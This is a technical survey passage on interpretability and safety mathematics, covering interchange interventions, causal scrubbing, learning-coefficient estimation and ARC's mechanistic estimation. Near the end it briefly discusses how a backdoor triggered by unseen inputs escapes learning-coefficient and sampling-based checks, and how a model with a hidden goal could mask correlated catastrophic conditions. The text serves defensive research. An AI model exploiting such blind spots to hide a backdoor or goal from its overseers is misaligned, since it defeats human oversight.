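Sampling makes the number of swaps manageable. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps. To estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

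$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

swaps at random. For one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is 18,445, whether the full check has a million swaps or a trillion. These must be fresh swaps that played no part in choosing the matching. The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixes $n$ in advance, though Asiaee provides other intervals that stay valid for someone who watches the results and stops early. Changing how often each variable is part of a swap changes the claim. And an average leaves room for exceptions: at 99.9% accuracy, a thousand of the adder's million swaps still fail.

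### Learning the matching

A matching made of whole neurons can miss structure that is really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that determines whether two bits are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits rotated by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

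The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. If we match $h_1$ with $x_1$ and swap its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the algorithm has two ones and outputs "yes". The network outputs "no", because 0.60 from the source plus 0.94 from the base is only 1.54. If we rotate the activations back by 20° before the swap and forward again after it, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "yes".

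Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Let $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source, $R$ a rotation, and $P$ the operation that keeps only the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable. The swapped activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P R\,h(s) + (I - P) R\,h(b)\right)$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

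Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small MLP that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. They also tried it on BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The table gives the accuracy of the best matching found on the training swaps, where chance is about 0.50.

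| Network and layer | Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Brute-force search over neuron groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 16 neurons per layer, layer 1 | Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Same MLP, layer 3 | Both equalities | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Same MLP, layer 1 | Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | Negation, and whether one word entails the other | 1.00 | 0.56 |

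Despite its perfect score, BERT had apparently stored the identities of the two words without yet comparing them. Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the part that supposedly held the relation between the words, and could split that part into the two identities with an accuracy of 0.98. The same procedure failed on the MLP, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

The original method needs a separate search to choose how many coordinates to give each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes that search by learning the number too, and applies the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

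### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary swap leaves everything outside the matched neurons as it was on the base input, so the network can still use information outside the proposal. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It treats an explanation as a list of activations that can be replaced without affecting the network's behaviour, then replaces them all at once.

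For the adder on (1, 2, 3), the explanation implies that the neurons for $s$ depend only on the sum of the first two digits. The program therefore fills those neurons with their values from a random input with the same sum, such as (3, 0, 8). It fills the neurons for $c$ from an input whose third digit is 3, and all other neurons from unrelated inputs. The output should still be 6, but it will usually change if the network also relies on a neuron that the explanation leaves out. Researchers commonly score the result by the share of the network's performance that remains, from 0% for a baseline without the relevant information to 100% for no loss. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports using the test to refine an account of how a small language model continues repeated sequences, and to study a model that checks whether brackets balance.

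A high score is evidence that the discarded information doesn't matter on the sampled inputs, but it doesn't show that the explanation is informative. The claim that every activation depends on the exact input always gets a perfect score, because it permits no replacements. A high score also doesn't prove that the network computes everything in the explanation. Suppose a network outputs only whether the sum of three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ is even, and internally keeps only whether $a + b$ is even. The explanation that it computes the full sum $a + b$ still passes, because inputs with the same sum also agree on whether it is even. Interchange interventions can't expose this mistake either, since the output after every swap is the same whether the network computes the full sum or only whether it is even. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), interchange accuracy depends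 only on the algorithm's output, not on its variables or causal graph.

### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction does. The map between activations and variables could be any function that has an inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

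- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network answers correctly on every input.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the assumption that different inputs produce different activations with probability 1.

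The adder shows how the proof works. Since the activations still determine the input, a map can recover the input from them. It writes $a + b$ into one coordinate and the identity of the input into the others. A swap then creates a combination that no input produces, such as a sum of 9 with the input (1, 2, 3). The inverse map can assign any unused activations to this combination, so it assigns ones that make the network output $9 + 3 = 12$. The network passes every swap even if it never computes $a + b$, because the map computes the sum and selects activations that give the right output.

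Proving that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible, invertible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, these reached over 80% accuracy on MLPs with random weights. On trained MLPs, accuracy no longer fell from layer 1 to layer 3, so the earlier finding about where the network holds the equalities depended on using rotations as the maps.

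They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task, in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Randomly initialised models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption, but the flexible maps still reached almost perfect accuracy on them at every size. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training.

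Another experiment used an MLP trained to compute a logical formula through one particular pair of intermediate results, so the right answer was known in advance. The MLP was then tested for that algorithm and for an equivalent one with different intermediate results. With linear maps, the true algorithm got a perfect score and the other got about 75%, but with flexible maps the difference almost vanished.

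Training didn't always find a map. For the algorithm that only copies the first object in the equality task, flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy when they had to fit 1.28 million swaps, but reached over 99% on 1,000 swaps. The practical danger therefore depends on how much the map can memorise.

### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations can fit the same network even when the maps from an algorithm's variables to neurons are very simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits, a network small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two algorithms and matched variables only with groups of neurons. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with a total of 159 different perfect matchings.

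Starting from circuits didn't produce a unique explanation. In one network, 85 parts could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. In similar networks, the median number of explanations that matched perfectly rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

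These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same enumeration on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger digit classifier, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. They also suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network on the tested inputs can use any explanation that passes the test. However, two explanations that agree on every tested swap may give different predictions for other inputs, and safety arguments often depend on those inputs.

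### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Some evidence supports this hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly and uses causally, although small recurrent networks do have such encodings. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps also rose and fell roughly with the model's ability.

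But linear maps can also create variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with one extra neuron, $g$, which is −1 if a sentence's subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. No later part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction, $n$, decides the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. For any single person, $n = -1$. Consider the linear map

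$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g$$

whose inverse sets $n = z_1 + z_2$. A sentence about a man has $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0$. Swapping in $z_1 = 1$ from a sentence about a woman makes $n = 1$, and the model now prefers "are". In the other direction, the swap gives $n = -3$, and the model prefers "is". Swaps between men and women therefore support the absurd algorithm "women take plural verbs", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

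*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation. The experiments found such a map for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

A more plausible case involves Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable records whether the ones digits produce a carry. For 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" should change the answer to 81. Researchers couldn't reliably find this variable using rotations. Using a slightly more flexible map, which also allows a linear transformation of two rotated coordinates, they found a plane in layer 20 that controls the answer as predicted. But when they deleted that plane from the activations, accuracy fell only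 to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted random planes. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane to add.

### New inputs and simpler maps

Testing the map on new kinds of input is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. This is the best evidence that the random-model result came from memorisation. This test rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out the carry variable in Llama, which also worked on held-out problems. If a direction separates new inputs as well as old ones, a spurious link to another direction will generalise too.

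Researchers can also report how complex a map has to be to reach high accuracy. In the Pythia experiments, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training progressed, while the eight-layer map had it from the start, so the simpler maps were more informative. It is also useful to run the same search on random networks as a baseline, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2023. Rotations did not improve accuracy on small random networks, but did when the hidden layers were far larger than the input. Deciding how much complexity to accept is difficult. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same question with probes, small classifiers trained on activations, and never settled it.

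### An assumption that more computing cannot replace

For a fixed map, trying every swap can prove that replacing these coordinates on these inputs always gives the output the algorithm predicts. Concluding that the network implements the algorithm also requires assuming that the map follows an encoding the network uses. Testing more swaps reduces uncertainty about the accuracy but provides no evidence for this assumption.

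Testing whether a network implements an algorithm differs from robustness verification, where a longer search can prove a query that was left open. Compact proofs do not need to assume that the parts an explanation leaves out are unimportant, because they bound the effect of those parts. Interchange accuracy does not bound this effect, and a wrong map between the algorithm and the network can score 100%.

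Two-digit addition has 8,100 problems, which gives about 66 million swaps for the carry variable. A well-equipped laboratory could run them all and measure exactly how accurately the plane in Llama's layer 20 controls the carry. Evidence on whether Llama uses that plane when it adds would still have to come from other experiments, such as deleting the plane, or from a training method that fixes the encoding in advance.

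## Measuring model complexity with the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of a trained network's solution by how far the weights can move before the loss, the error that training minimises, starts to rise. On large networks, researchers can usually only estimate it by sampling, but mathematicians have derived exact values for one family of networks, including some with 100 million weights. Researchers can therefore check the estimates against exact values at a scale where tests of circuits and algorithms rarely have a known right answer.

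### How fast the good region shrinks

Let $L(w)$ be a network's average loss over the data distribution, and let $w^*$ be a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above $L(w^*)$. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, proved that as $\epsilon$ shrinks,

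$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is the multiplicity, a whole number. When $m = 1$, the logarithm drops out. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local version for the neighbourhood of one solution.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is at most $\epsilon$ for $w$ between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, then $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first region by a factor of 10, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only by a factor of about 3, from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower coefficient therefore means the weight needs less precision.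 Specifying the region takes $\lambda$ more bits each time $\epsilon$ halves.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, a model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, so the coefficient just counts parameters. Neural networks are different because many changes to their weights leave the function unchanged. A single 10-by-10 matrix has 100 weights and a coefficient of 50. The product of two such matrices has 200 weights but can represent exactly the same functions. A target function has rank 2 if its output varies in only two directions. For such a target, a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the product a coefficient of 42, lower than the single matrix's 50, at the most degenerate solutions, where the weights have the most freedom to move.

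### What the theory proves

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps every setting of the weights and gives each a probability according to how well it fits the data. For $n$ training examples with average loss $L_n(w)$ and prior $\varphi(w)$, the free energy of a region is

$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A low free energy means that the region receives a lot of probability. For a small region around $w^*$, the theory proves that

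$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

where the last term is random but doesn't grow with $n$. Bayesian learning therefore trades loss against complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda = 50$. By the two leading terms, the simpler solution wins until there are about 43,000 examples, after which the more accurate one takes over.

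The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the weights lie in a bounded region, and that the model's log-probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that power series describe them locally. The ReLU isn't analytic because it has a corner at zero, but the theorem can sometimes hold without these conditions. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the loss varies from example to example near the optimum. This assumption holds automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether it holds for real data. The local version also requires that no equally good solution nearby is more degenerate than $w^*$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly cover stochastic gradient descent, the method used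 to train real networks.

### Why exact values are rare

Computing $\lambda$ exactly requires finding new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers, so that we can read off the exponent as in the $w^4$ example. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates always exist, but finding them is intractable in general. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for polynomials in two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for nonlinear networks with three layers. These bounds match the known values in a case with one input.

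### Deriving the estimator

Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula. Dropping its smaller terms and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{F_n - nL_n(w^*)}{\log n}$$

The free energy is an integral over all the nearby weights, which is too hard to compute directly. But Watanabe had shown in 2013 that a certain average has the same leading terms. It is the average of $nL_n(w)$ when the probability of each $w$ is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, with $\beta = 1/\log n$. Substituting this average for $F_n$ gives the estimator:

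$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The estimate measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights vary around $w^*$. It is correct for the two examples above. When the loss is $w^2$, its average is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. When the loss is $w^4$, its average is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4.

Watanabe proved that the estimator is right on average as $n$ grows, provided that the average over weights is computed exactly within a bounded neighbourhood of $w^*$. A strict boundary is awkward for a sampler, so Lau and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2$, that grows with distance from $w^*$. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable values of $\gamma$.

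### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

The program approximates the average by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\right) + \text{noise of variance } \eta$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch of examples. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the second term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. The user has to choose:

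- the step size $\eta$
- the strength $\gamma$ of the pull towards $w^*$
- the inverse temperature $\beta$, if $1/\log n$ doesn't work in practice
- the number of examples $n$ and the batch size
- the number of steps, and how many early ones to discard
- the number of independent runs
- whether to scale the steps differently for different weights.

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't move far enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the run diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler reaches a region with a lower loss than the starting point. If $\gamma$ is too large, the pull toward the starting point outweighs the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the landscape. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and averaging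 only the steps after that.

With small batches, the samples are no longer formally guaranteed to follow the intended distribution. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tests how much accuracy this loses by comparing SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000 examples.

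### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. Their loss landscapes are complicated even though the functions they compute are linear, and Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and ran the sampler for 10,000 to 50,000 steps on each. The estimates closely followed the exact values across the whole range, including when the sampler started from trained weights. The researchers tuned the sampler's settings once for each size class, and some runs diverged.

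The comparison was imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optimal solutions, while the sampler measured one randomly chosen solution, whose coefficient could have been higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and on more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. For the typical solutions, computing the exact value requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which becomes infeasible for larger networks.

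### Why convergence proofs don't apply

Proofs that SGLD eventually samples from the right distribution assume a limit on the gradient, such as that it grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that a deep linear network with $N > 1$ layers violates these assumptions, because its loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$.

On the loss $w^4$, the sampler's steps can move it away from the minimum. With $n\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and no pull or noise, each step replaces $w$ with $w - 0.2w^3$. A step from $w = 1$ lands closer to the minimum, at 0.8, but a step from $w = 5$ lands at −20, and the next lands at 1,580. A sampler with noise will eventually reach such a point, so a proof about its long-run behaviour is impossible here. Practical runs are short and stay near $w^*$, where the sampler often works well, though nobody has yet explained why theoretically.

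### Which samplers work

All five samplers could get the average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two samplers that adapt the step for each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, most clearly in the networks with a million weights or more.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to many times $d/2$, the theoretical maximum. They also tried it on single attention heads in a four-layer language model, where no exact values exist. It gave consistent estimates over training and again failed obviously when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

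Accuracy also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical solutions, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Nobody knows in advance how degenerate an ordinary network's solution is, so these errors can't be corrected. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other networks can have, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on other networks. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) provides exact local values for another case and suggests testing the estimator on it.

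### Detecting changes during training

A deep linear network trained from very small initial weights learns in stages. The loss stays flat, drops, and flattens again, and the rank of the function rises with each drop. Furman and Lau estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and found that it rose at each stage as the loss fell. This confirms that the estimate responds to a known structural change, but the same stages can already be seen in the loss curve.

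The coefficient is more useful where the loss doesn't distinguish between models. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on test images. According to *Math for AI safety*, the wider programme of tracking jumps in the coefficient during training has had only preliminary validation, mostly on small networks.

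### Compressibility

A solution that tolerates imprecise weights should also be easy to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this idea into a theorem about codes. If a sender describes a model and then uses it to encode $n$ data points, there is a code whose excess length over the ideal one grows as $\lambda \log n$. They also give a less formal argument about rounding weights to a grid. If each cell of the grid must have no more volume than the region with loss below $\epsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

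$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

This doesn't prove that the rounded network works, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints saved during training, they found the smallest number of levels to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though they left some checkpoints out of the fits. Each estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor.

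The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities tend to rise as training continues, and any two steadily rising quantities will correlate. Plotting the number of levels against training time gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare models trained for the same time but with different coefficients. Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the researchers approximated the weight matrices with smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the coefficient, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Results from removing attention heads were too erratic to compare.

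### Orderings and absolute values

The Pythia estimates were in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic. They could not use $\beta = 1/\log n$, the only setting with a theoretical justification, because it made the estimates unstable. They set $n\beta$ to 30 instead, and the estimate changes with this choice. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 then means the average loss during sampling was about 3.3 above the trained model's. $\lambda$ is defined in the limit where this difference goes to zero, so the sampler measured the loss landscape at a much coarser scale.

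Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often two networks' estimates were in the same order as their true coefficients. The adaptive samplers did well over a wide range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. An error that affects all estimates about equally doesn't change their order, which is why Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings. But since the errors depend on how degenerate a solution is, the estimates for two very different solutions could still be in the wrong order.

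### One number for many structures

Even with an exact coefficient, researchers couldn't tell which structure a network contains, because two networks can use different algorithms and have the same coefficient. Similarly, a jump in the coefficient during training shows that something changed, but not what. Estimating the coefficient for one attention head at a time narrows down the location, but researchers still need other methods to learn what the head does. *Patterning* (2026), for example, uses the coefficient to measure a solution's complexity and a separate tool, called susceptibilities, to connect structure to the training data.

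A low coefficient doesn't imply a simple function either. In response to criticism from the researcher Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If the data come from the identity function, the best weight is 1 and the coefficient is 1/2. If they come from the lookup table, the best weight is 0 and the coefficient is only 1/16, because $w^8$ hardly changes near zero. The coefficient measures how hard a function is for this model to represent. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity are more closely related in real networks, but this is still a conjecture.

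The coefficient also depends on the data used to measure the loss, and an average over those data gives no worst-case guarantee. If a neuron responds only to a trigger that never appears in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. The coefficient is therefore the same whether those weights do nothing or produce a backdoor.

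## Estimating average behaviour from the weights instead of samples

The weights that produce a backdoor are part of the network even if no test input triggers it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to use the weights to estimate how often a network will behave in a given way, including ways that no test has shown. Computing such an average exactly means solving a counting problem, which is even harder than finding a single bad input. Proofs that avoid the counting often give bounds that are far too loose. ARC therefore doesn't try to prove its estimates. It deduces them from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

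### The presumption of independence

The compact proofs for Max-of-K were loose partly because they had to allow for small leftover terms all adding up, although the signs of those terms mostly cancel. A heuristic argument uses the typical sum instead. It relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

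Mathematicians often reason this way about problems they can't solve, for example to predict that there are infinitely many twin primes. The conclusion may be wrong, and a newly discovered connection can change it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling, using a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, and the 1,000 values we compute add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 30/1,000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator could presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated. It would then expect the values we haven't computed to average 0, so its estimate would be $30/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000003.

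This estimate would be badly wrong if the values were related. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. According to ARC, the presumption that the values are unrelated would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody has proved comparable theorems for most neural networks.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour. ARC applies this rule to individual neurons and other components as well as to the whole network. An estimator may still use randomness to choose which parts to examine closely.

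### Three one-in-a-million events

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a simple example to show what can be gained. A detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model, the detector and the inputs shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

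$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one such output. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, or fewer if we also understand the structure of each condition.

This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one hidden feature of the model caused all three, they would always occur together, and the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Measuring each condition separately would give the same results in both cases. An estimator for safety work therefore has to find the connections that matter, because a model with a hidden goal could contain one like this.

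### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, if it receives suitable advice. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context, which specifies the question. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for all weights a piece of advice $\pi$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

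- **Time:** $G$ takes at most a constant times as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
- **Error:** averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

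- **Advice:** the length of $\pi$ is at most a constant times the length of $\theta$.
- **Method:** $G$ is mechanistic.

The context keeps the advice from simply stating the answer, which it could do if there were only one question. Advice of limited length can't list the answers for all contexts, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with many of them. The advice can be as long as the network and as unreadable to people, because only the estimator has to use it.

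Useful advice might exist even if no one can find it, so a second version of the principle requires an explaining algorithm that finds the advice in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The algorithm would run alongside training and build up the advice as structure forms in the weights, partly because cryptography suggests that structure can be hidden in the finished weights.

An estimator that only matches sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. The variance of an event with a small probability $p$ is about $p$, so an estimator that always returns zero meets the error condition whenever $p \le \varepsilon^2$. Given the time for a million runs, it could return zero for any single event rarer than one in a million. The Alignment Research Center hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks,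 which are highly structured, but the principle doesn't imply this.

ARC also tried to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal requirement. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/N$ with the number of samples $N$, so its sum over all $N$ is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite sum, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, which they verified in Lean. The original conjecture is therefore very likely false. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, but it makes a simple formal replacement for the principle less likely. Such a replacement would be useful in practice because AI systems work much better on purely formal problems.

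### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the name "no-coincidence principle" for the belief that surprising facts have reasons. For example, if simple heuristic reasoning predicts that a network outputs 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time and chance can't explain the gap, then some structure in the network should explain it.

ARC's precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, concerns reversible circuits that turn strings of $3n$ bits into other strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in $2^n$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none of them did. The conjecture holds that there is a fast verifier with two properties:

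- for every circuit that has this coincidence, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The verifier's acceptance is evidence of a reason but not a proof, because the verifier may be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits. A heuristic explanation differs from a certificate in allowing such errors.

### Cumulant propagation

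So far ARC's best method for neural networks is cumulant propagation. It follows a statistical description of all the inputs through the network, instead of following each input individually. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, where they are all zero.

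In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this to MLPs whose inputs are independent standard Gaussians. In the description of the input, every average is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0. Each layer then changes the description in two steps.

The first step applies the weight matrix $W$, which turns the averages $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, and multiplies cumulants of order $k$ by $k$ copies of $W$. This step is exact for the cumulants that the program tracks.

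The activation function $\phi$ requires an approximation. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian inputs, and keep only some of the terms. If the inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ to two neurons are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their outputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)} a_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k$$

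where the coefficients $a_k$ depend on the function and on the average and variance of each input. Further terms, which involve the higher cumulants, correct for inputs that aren't quite Gaussian. In a wide network these corrections are small, because each neuron adds up a large number of activations.

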